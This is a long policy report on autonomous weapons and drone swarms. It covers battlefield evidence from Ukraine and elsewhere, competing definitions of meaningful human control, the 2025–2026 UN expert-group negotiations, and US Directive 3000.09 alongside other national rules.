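Ukraine uses small swarms, but the drones in them mostly carry out decisions people have made. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes groups of drones that use software from the company Swarmer to decide among themselves which attacks first and when. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a typical group had only three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. Letting drones settle the order and timing of an attack helps a short-staffed unit, but it is a much smaller decision than choosing whom to attack. The evidence comes from the company and from soldiers who use its software.

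The same article calls such swarms a "battlefield staple", which seems exaggerated. Resilience Media reports that lone operators still fly most FPV drones in Ukraine one at a time. Auterion's drones also operate individually there.

Humans can still be in control of battles that headlines describe as having no soldiers. In December 2024, dozens of Ukrainian ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry. CSIS notes that people steered them all by remote control.

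The strongest claim about Ukraine is still the detailed account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, of the 2024 test near Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the mission as a one-off in which the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test* reports that later reconnaissance found "a couple" of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Something else could have killed the soldiers on such a heavily contested front, so this remains the maker's claim.

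### Libya, Gaza and the wars of 2026

The first widely reported case of an autonomous drone attack is also one of the most doubtful. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya a year earlier, when forces allied with the Tripoli government pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel listed the Turkish Kargu-2 among the weapons the pursuing forces used. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that it was programmed to attack without a link to its operator, a capability the panel described as "fire, forget and find".

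The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously, though many newspapers took its report to mean that a robot had killed people on its own initiative for the first time. Wreckage could confirm that the drones were in Libya, but the panel published no evidence of the mode in which they flew, so its wording is the only evidence of autonomous use. The head of the manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though the company had an interest in saying so.

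Israel's use of a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021 is better established, but it provides less evidence about autonomy. Israeli newspapers, relying on military sources, described more than 30 missions in which a paratroop company used the drones to help find militants and rocket launchers. These accounts are close to an official statement that the swarm existed, but they don't establish that any drone chose what to attack.

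No drone is publicly documented as having chosen its own target in Sudan, Iran or the Gulf in 2026. Both sides in Sudan's civil war have used remotely piloted drones and long-range attack drones. Iran's Shahed drones normally fly to coordinates that people enter before launch, so, like old cruise missiles, they do not choose their own targets. In the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, AI reportedly helped people select targets.

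Air defence has for decades been the main exception to human target selection. In January 2024, the American destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile, according to American officials. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers a mile in little more than five seconds, so a person can hardly approve each burst. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* argues that requiring approval for every interception can lead to deaths in a mass drone attack, but it also says that full autonomy is rare and that most systems have an operator in or on the loop.

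### How often does a person still choose?

Nobody publishes a count, but judging by the available numbers, a person probably chose the target in well over nine out of ten drone strikes in Ukraine in 2025. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it contracted for that year, and most of these features only helped to track or reach a target. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says drones with its technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. Even if all of them had happened in 2025, they would be less than 1 percent of the roughly 820,000 drone hits Ukraine says it confirmed on video that year. A spokesperson for the Ukrainian armed forces declined to comment on Meier's figures.

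As another rough check, the 2,200 Molniya-2s Russia launched in September 2025 equal about 3 percent of Ukraine's average monthly hits that year. Even if all of them had chosen their own targets, which is very unlikely, autonomous attacks would have remained a small minority. The share could have grown since, because drones without antennas appeared in larger groups in 2026. *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted press feature, likewise finds that drones under full human control remain far more common and cause most battlefield wounds. It also says that no publicly known drone in the war automates every step of a mission, which is hard to reconcile with the later V2Us.

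These estimates could miss a change in software. Meier says a human commander always checks the target before an Auterion drone attacks, but the technology can already complete an attack without that check. ZIR can follow a target that an operator has confirmed, and its makers are developing a mode in which the drone searches a zone and attacks what it finds. The hardware may look the same whether or not a human confirms the target. The Swedish test drone and the V2U both carry a computer from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family, and both reportedly run versions of the same widely available recognition software.

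An investigator who finds such a computer can tell that the drone could recognise objects, but not whether it chose one as its target. Flight logs and mission files could show whether someone had marked a single vehicle or loaded a whole class of targets. Armed forces and manufacturers rarely release those records, and the explosion usually destroys the copy on board the drone.

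## What does meaningful human control require?

Most accounts of meaningful human control require someone to understand what a weapon is likely to do, judge that using it would be lawful, and limit its effects. They differ on how many strikes one decision may cover and whether anyone must be able to intervene after launch.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. In April 2013 the group called on the British government to insist on meaningful human control over individual attacks. It reasoned that hardly anyone would accept a machine that used force with no human control. It also reasoned that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without knowing what is going on, has little control. The group included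 the word "meaningful" to rule out such cases.

In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote a paper for the group on what meaningful human control requires. They argued that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that its users should have accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings. They also said that someone must be able to act in time and be accountable for the result.

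Campaigners, the Red Cross and many states adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". Others rejected it, including the United States, which prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". They argued that international humanitarian law contains no such standard, and that "control" could mean supervising a weapon throughout its flight. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) therefore looked for more flexible wording. "Context-appropriate" allows less supervision of a ship's gun than of a drone above a town. "Judgement" suited governments that see the human role mainly as a decision before the attack, while "control" suited those that also want people to be able to carry out that decision.

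The standard then weakened. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a November 2024 draft would have prohibited systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The GGE's December 2025 text says only that such judgement and control is "needed" and that states "should" ensure it.

In the last week of talks, states disagreed over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records that Israel preferred the second because it thought the first suggested ongoing control over the weapon while it operates. Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" could mean that a machine controls itself, and Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted "human" to apply to both words. The final report uses the order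 Israel preferred. The change may matter in practice, because Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need.

The older phrase is still used outside the negotiated text. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC urged governments not to wait any longer if they want to keep "meaningful human control" over force.

### The Red Cross: control over effects

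The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the GGE that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC does not insist on direct control of the weapon itself. A navy can control the effects of a gun that fires by itself if the crew knows what the gun will shoot at and other ships are out of range.

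The ICRC wants limits on what the weapon may attack, for how long, over what area and how many times, along with a supervisor who can intervene and switch it off. These limits reinforce each other. If civilian vehicles appear at a steady rate per square kilometre, halving both the radius of the area and the duration of the mission cuts the number the weapon encounters to one-eighth. The ICRC gives no maximum figures, because two hours may be short over open sea but far too long beside a road that refugees use.

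The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but could be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's status seldom changes in this way. The ICRC opposes autonomous weapons that target people at all, because a soldier may be wounded or surrender before the strike.

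### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked in 2018 what control could mean when nobody is steering. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a mental process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines:

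- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. Suppose a commander wants to destroy tanks but spare crews who surrender. A drone that would attack a surrendering crew fails the tracking test, even if no crew ever surrenders. But the system includes its operators, so the same drone could pass if a person watching the video would reliably notice a surrender and stop the attack.

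On this account, having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee control. If an officer approves each name on a target list after 20 seconds, evidence that one of the men is a civilian would seldom change the outcome. A system with nobody in the loop could, in principle, be under control.

The theory is harder to apply than the Red Cross's limits. An inspector can check whether a drone has a two-hour timer, but there is no agreed way to measure how well it tracks reasons. The theory also has to specify whose reasons are relevant, because a swarm that carried out a massacre exactly as its commander wished would track the commander's reasons perfectly, but not moral ones.

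### What happened to the control measures

The December 2025 draft listed five measures through which states should ensure human judgement and control. Four remained by July 2026, and states changed them again in September. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, compared the June draft with the final report.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
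|---|---|
| A. A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Probably kept in some form, though Israel wanted to cut the legal and ethical assessment |
| B. Effects that users can anticipate and control, through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Changed: the limit on engagements is gone, and the others probably remain |
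| C. No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Dropped according to Hankyoreh 21, but possibly only weakened |
| D. Timely deactivation by people, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | Probably kept |
| E. Use only within a defined perimeter and against military objects | The restriction to military objects was gone by July, and limits on area probably survive under B |

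The entries marked "probably" are inferences, based on Hankyoreh 21 not mentioning those measures among the deletions and the GGE's chair saying afterwards that the report still specifies how people exercise control. Measure C is the hardest to settle. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey told the meeting a few hours before the adoption that it read paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised. Either the clause was deleted that evening or a weaker version survived, such as the one Israel had proposed, which would forbid only changes that violate IHL and would not require human authorisation.

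States also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon. Israel, South Korea and the United States saw them as tools to use where they help. The chair proposed an introductory sentence that Norway described as making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording helped states agree, but it lets each government interpret the list as it likes.

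Deletions elsewhere in the report also affect human control. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records calls to restore wording on predictability. The June draft did require states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what the weapons do. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear, and a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Turkey said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. According to Hankyoreh 21, none of the four terms is in the final report. States also removed a clause against using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Austria was baffled, because no delegation had challenged that clause before.

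### Fifty drones for two hours

Suppose a commander sends 50 drones, each with one warhead, to attack armoured vehicles in a marked area for two hours. Recent pictures show no civilians there, and the commander judges the attack lawful. An operator can watch and recall the drones but doesn't approve each strike.

If one lawful decision at launch is enough, the commander has already met the requirement for control. The mission also fits most of the Red Cross's limits, since armoured vehicles are military by nature and the drones can strike at most 50 times. Article 36's original standard, control over individual attacks, is harder to meet because a single decision covers up to 50 strikes. A government could call all the strikes one attack, but the commander would know less about each target as the definition of an attack grew to cover more of them.

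After 70 minutes an armoured ambulance drives into the area, and the software labels it an armoured vehicle. Anyone who thinks a decision at launch is enough would ask whether the commander should have expected ambulances. The ambulance falls within the limits on target type, area and time, so on the Red Cross's account its protection depends on the operator noticing it. Under the tracking condition, if neither the software nor the operator can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, the system was never under meaningful control, even on missions where no ambulance appears.

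Tracing may also fail if the engineers know that their software confuses the two vehicles but know nothing about the mission, while the commander knows the mission but not the flaw. In a swarm, it may be unclear which machine made the mistake. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a networked weapon, the parts that detect, confirm and attack a target may change with the circumstances.

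Now suppose that jamming cuts the operator's link after 20 minutes. In the remaining 100 minutes, a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour can cover 50 kilometres, so the commander's pictures soon become a poor guide to who is in the area. The Red Cross would want the drones to deactivate, unless the limits still kept their effects under control. Tracking would allow them to continue if the software could respond to ambulances and surrenders as well as a careful operator, which no known software can. Measure D in the December draft requires that people be able to deactivate the weapon "and/or" that it have a mechanism that disables it. A timer that disarms the drones after two hours might satisfy this, even though nobody could recall them before then.

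The deleted limit on engagements would have made a large difference here. Norway wanted weapons to need some kind of reauthorisation after a certain number of strikes. With a limit of ten, a flaw shared by all the drones could cause at most ten wrong strikes before someone reviewed the results, instead of 50.

An operator may even be able to approve every strike. Fifty strikes in two hours average one every two minutes and 24 seconds. If the operator rejected two proposals for every one approved, there would still be 48 seconds for each proposal. These averages would not hold during jamming or if a column of 30 vehicles arrived at once.

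### Is a decision at launch enough?

Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and mission planning, without supervising the weapon afterwards. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully.

Norway replied that it wasn't asking for constant control. It based its argument on the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war. If circumstances change and the law requires a new judgement, someone must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. A commander who has no link to the weapon can also do little to fulfil the duty to call off an unlawful attack. Israel, Turkey and the United States are not parties to the protocol, though they accept many of the same duties as customary law.

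Pakistan distinguished between a commander's care and their capacity to intervene. A diligent commander might check everything before launch and still be unable to stop the weapon when a bus appears.

I think both positions should account for how much can change after launch. A shell lands within a minute or so, and air-defence missiles usually fly for little longer, so a decision at launch covers nearly everything that matters. The same argument is much weaker for the 50 drones, because they search for two hours in a place where civilians can arrive.

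### Accuracy, lawful effects and vagueness

Manual control can also make attacks less accurate. When Ukrainian operators steer drones by hand through jamming, they miss far more often than software does over the last few hundred metres. This is a good argument against constant manual control, but none of the main accounts of meaningful human control requires that. If a person marks a tank and software steers the drone into it more reliably than the person could, the result is more likely to match the person's decision.

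A more basic objection is that IHL requires lawful effects, not human control. Israel told the GGE that human judgement and control are possible means of complying with the law, not a separate requirement. The ICRC partly agrees, since it also focuses on effects. But the law requires people to decide before an attack whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and they need grounds for that expectation. If testing could show that a weapon hardly ever attacks the wrong object where it will be used, the case for further supervision would be weak. Testing can rarely show this for a swarm searching a contested area.

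Critics are right that "meaningful" is vague. Armed forces routinely apply other vague terms, such as "feasible" and "excessive", but they have decades of manuals and cases to guide them. Vagueness also makes the principle easy to endorse. At a September 2026 meeting, Russia called human control an important element in complying with IHL but said that states should decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations transcript. By then, Russian drones without antennas were attacking Ukraine. States would find it harder to endorse specific limits on time, area and number of strikes and then ignore them.

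### When nobody foresaw the outcome

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a learning machine does something its makers and users could not predict. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Suppose a commander orders a drone to attack tanks and it destroys an ambulance. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes make mistakes, and could not have foreseen this one. The commander did not order the attack on the ambulance, and punishing the drone would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths.

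One reply is that the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. A commander can also be to blame for taking the risk of using the weapon, just as a driver who knows their brakes may fail is responsible for a crash even if they couldn't have predicted where it would happen. The gap in responsibility is then limited to cases where everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still failed in a way nobody could have expected. Armies already accept such accidents with ordinary shells, though autonomous weapons could make them more common and harder to explain.

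Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. Control could help through tracing, which requires someone to understand the weapon before anyone uses it. But an army could also name an officer as responsible on a form without giving that officer meaningful control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely influence, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An operator who has three seconds to veto a strike could easily end up in that role.

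### Human dignity

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, if a person is killed, another person should at least have thought about that death. A machine that matches a body to a target profile can't understand that it is ending a life. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, makes a similar case for banning autonomous weapons that target people.

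Sceptics answer that war has never offered much dignity. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away knows nothing about the men in it, and a soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects the victim. If machines killed fewer civilians, insisting on human decisions would lead to more civilian deaths for the sake of a principle that many of the victims might not share. Defenders can reply that the gunner at least chose to shell that trench at that moment and could have held fire, but this shows little consideration for the men inside.

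The argument is also hard to limit to weapons that target people. The 50 drones look for vehicles, but the crews inside will die too, and it is not obvious why sorting soldiers by their vehicles respects them more than sorting them by their uniforms. The ICRC's practical reason for treating weapons that target people differently from those that target vehicles is easier to defend. A soldier on foot can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and software may not detect this.

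## What do national military rules demand?

No major military power is known to require a person to approve every strike. The most detailed public rules are in US Directive 3000.09, which sets a general standard for human judgment and a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive revised by early September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December.

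### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Just Security notes that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

The standard concerns decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A commander could meet it by studying an area, concluding that the only vehicles there are enemy tanks, and launching drones that choose among the tanks.

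Many people, including some in the Pentagon, wrongly believe that US policy requires a human to authorise each engagement. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, told reporters this in February 2021, and CSIS called it "simply wrong". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official made much the same claim in June 2026, citing the directive as proof that an operator has always been "in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the directive, which explains how to get autonomous weapons approved.

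The official may have described current practice correctly. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive autonomous weapon, and interprets the directive as not currently authorising any. But the directive permits such weapons once senior officials approve them, so practice could change without any change to the directive.

### Two reviews before the first use

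An autonomous weapon that needs senior review goes through these steps:

1. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator.
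2. Engineers and the armed services test it.
3. Before anyone uses it in operations, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three decide again. They now need test results, trained operators and a completed legal review. They also need proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
4. After that, the service that owns the weapon monitors it. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures become substantially different, both reviews start again.

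A working group from several Pentagon offices advises the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the group did not change who makes the decision.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review.

| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that can only attack the tank an operator has marked | No, it is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with an added mode in which it searches for tanks and attacks them | Yes |
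| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No |
| A supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against other drones | No |
| The same gun, if it is also meant to choose people as targets | Yes |
| A jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | No, if its effects are non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| A swarm that hunts for tanks in a marked area | Yes |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles dates from 2023. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it had made an armed robot dog easier to develop. It would probably also cover boats like those in the hypothetical clash near a reef, so a weapon that could start a fight by accident could skip the most senior check. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and must meet the human-judgment standard.

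In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The testing rules, the human-judgment standard and the legal review requirement, which appear in other parts of the directive, still apply. But under a waiver, senior officials don't check that these requirements have been met.

It is hard to judge how well the review works because nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often it happens. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had ever triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required it, or developers kept a person in the loop to avoid the paperwork. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials declined to discuss which weapons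 had gone through the process after the revision, and they were still saying little in June 2026.

### Tests without a pass mark

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Engineers must check that changes made after initial operational testing have not damaged critical safety features. These requirements address most of the problems that make autonomous weapons hard to predict.

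But the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires the Pentagon to "minimize" failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. One official could accept 100 trials without a failure while another demanded 30,000. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

Much therefore depends on who runs and judges the tests. The directive gives a large role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the military services that want the weapons. The office sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major programmes and decides how much retesting a changed weapon needs.

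In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut this office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon argued that much of the office's work was redundant and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. The services still test their own weapons, but the directive leaves some retesting to the office's discretion. With half the staff, it will probably order less retesting, even as software updates make retesting more necessary.

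### The revision that has not appeared

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that.

The 2023 text remains in force unless the Pentagon has replaced it without telling the public. By law, the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, but neither the secretary nor the committees have to publish it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which may contain related rules.

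Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon AI memo from January "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. That seems doubtful, because in June the White House ordered an update of the directive and a Pentagon official cited it as current policy. The memo may still have signaled to officers that speed now mattered more.

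NSPM-11 gives conflicting hints about what a revision would contain. It orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews or shorter tests. But it requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It stresses the chain of command but does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

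Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to more friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also argues that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally closes its bases to American forces. Horowitz is less worried, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Officers' past restrictions on Brimstone and other weapons partly support him, but those officers had alternatives and weren't under orders to hurry. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026). Many such weapons are exempt from senior review anyway.

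American targeting doctrine, which guides how staff find, rank and approve targets, has changed too. In late June Bloomberg reported on internal documents about the revision. The Russian news site Life.ru summarised the report as saying that AI would have a more important role in choosing targets. Life.ru went further in its headline, claiming that the Pentagon would entrust the choice to AI. Doctrine doesn't authorise a weapon to attack by itself, and a larger role for AI may only mean that more software proposes targets to people.

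Such software mostly falls outside Directive 3000.09, which excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that lists 1,000 buildings to bomb could therefore avoid the review that a single tank-hunting drone needs, even though the program's mistakes could kill far more people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system.

### What Congress has added and may add

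The House Armed Services Committee wants to close part of this gap. Its draft 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The Senate Armed Services Committee, which finished its own draft on 10 June, would write the human-judgment standard and the review process into law. Weapons would also need:

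- supervision by operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that enables manual control
- records of how the software selected its targets.

The draft would require the Pentagon to keep a register of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing figures on how often these weapons go wrong. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

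Read strictly, a requirement for supervision would rule out drones that hunt without a radio link, the kind that armies facing heavy jamming most want. But the committee took substantial parts of its text from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam that contains a loophole. The bill would require the ability to supervise or terminate an attack, guaranteeing human responsibility "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone designed to fly without a link.

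None of this appears to have become law by early December. The two chambers have to agree on one text, usually near the end of the year, and they often drop provisions in the process. LawAI described negotiations as under way in mid-2026.

The laws already in force require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive and, until the end of 2029, to report yearly on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Since the defence act for 2026, it must also report any waiver, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* notes that the same section adds legal reviews to the yearly report. Congress can therefore learn of a weapon it dislikes and refuse to fund it, but no American law forbids autonomous weapons as such.

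### Other armed forces

Other governments have published much less, and mostly principles instead of procedures.

| | Forbids or opposes | Permits | Leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Weapons with five extreme features | Highly autonomous weapons that people can suspend at any time | How its armed forces approve a weapon |
| **Russia** | Nothing specific beyond existing law | Human control in whatever form the state chooses | Whether anyone must be able to stop a drone after launch |
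| **United Kingdom** | Weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" | Control through limits set in advance | How much involvement is enough |
| **Israel** | Attacks that break the law of war | Autonomous weapons such as the Harpy | Almost all its internal rules |
| **Ukraine** | Attacks that break the law of war | Weapons with AI, with no public ban on autonomous attack | When a drone may choose its own target |
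| **NATO** | AI use that breaks the law or its six principles | Whatever its members' own rules allow | Any requirement to approve each strike |

In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of circumstances, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, as most readers assume, the definition covers hardly any weapon an army would want. A drone that attacks any tank in an area for two hours would fall outside the definition because it distinguishes tanks from other objects and doesn't learn.

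The same paper is stricter about acceptable weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. A drone that loses its radio link doesn't meet this requirement, but it may not count as unacceptable either, and China hasn't explained how it would treat such a weapon. Its 2019 defence white paper predicts that war will become "intelligent", and its military writers call for AI throughout the force. China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

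Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022. The concept keeps people responsible and mentions limits on targets, time and area as possible forms of control. Russia has argued in Geneva that direct control need not be the only option. It has defined autonomous weapons as uncrewed devices "other than ordnance". The V2U and Molniya are munitions that destroy themselves when they strike, so Russia could argue that its most autonomous weapons in Ukraine fall outside this definition.

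Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence allows human control through either real-time supervision or limits set before the attack, which is close to the American standard. The government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. This is hard to check because it has declined to adopt a definition of such weapons. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, is more practical. It makes named senior officials in each part of the defence ministry responsible for AI and requires them to assess its risks. Like Directive 3000.09, it relies on procedure, but it covers all military AI, not only weapons.

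Israel's army has described its rules for analysts who use AI to find targets, but no equivalent rules for the weapons themselves are public. A 2017 instruction on the law of war from Ukraine's defence ministry requires commanders to verify targets and take precautions, but it predates drones that recognise tanks. Ukrainian officials generally say that a human currently decides on each target, but no public rule would prevent them from changing this practice.

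The principles NATO adopted in 2021 are lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the alliance owns few weapons, and each member decides how to apply the principles to its own.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States and Israel are not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974.

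A reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions, such as use only at sea. A review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, so a commander still has to judge each attack.

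This works well for a new rifle bullet, which will behave the same way in ten years. But for an autonomous weapon, the reviewer needs to know how often the software confuses an ambulance with a troop carrier, and in what conditions. Lawyers can't work this out from a technical drawing, so the quality of the legal review depends on the quality of the testing.

Software updates make it unclear when a weapon becomes a new one that needs its own legal review. Suppose a company updates a drone's recognition software every two weeks and each review takes six weeks. By the time the lawyers approve one version, the company has released three more. If they review only major changes, someone has to decide which changes are major, and even a small retraining of a neural network may count as major.

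Lawyers could partly solve this problem by using the American list of triggers for a new senior review. They might approve a drone for attacking tanks in open country and let engineers improve its steering freely, but review it again before it attacks trucks or enters a town. Automated tests could run on every version and alert the lawyers if errors rise. People could still dispute the meaning of "substantially", particularly in wartime.

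Weapons that keep learning after launch are even harder to review, because the lawyers would have to approve behaviour that the weapon hasn't yet acquired. They could insist that it stop learning before it is armed, or that learning never change what it may attack. Without such a limit, it is hard to see how a state could honestly complete the review.

The duty is also easy to neglect because states review their own weapons, needn't publish the results, and no inspector checks their work. Only a minority of the treaty's parties are known to have a regular review procedure. Software that proposes targets may go unreviewed if a government doesn't consider it a weapon or a means of warfare.

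### What binds and what can be waived

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|
| The basic rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions | All warring parties | No government on its own |
| Legal review under Article 36 | Parties to Additional Protocol I | Nobody, while the state remains a party |
| American reporting laws | The Pentagon | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto |
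| Human judgment and testing under Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon and US forces | The Pentagon's leaders, by rewriting the directive |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon and US forces | The deputy secretary, by waiver |
| NATO's principles and national policy statements | Governments, politically | The governments that adopted them |

The rules that nobody can waive are the most general. They forbid attacks on civilians but set no numerical limit on how long a drone may search or how often it may fail. The specific requirements are mostly policy, which a government can change without anyone else's approval. If Congress wrote the American review into law, even in nearly the same words, a later defense secretary could no longer drop it with a memo.

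Describing a weapon as semi-autonomous is probably an easier way for developers to avoid the American review than getting a waiver, because Congress must now be told of each waiver. Developers who do this have to document that they intend no autonomous use, and commanders may not add such a use without approval. But the software may be able to attack without human involvement from the start, and outsiders can't see the document or the setting that keeps this ability switched off.

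## Does the fear of losing control slow deployment or speed it up?

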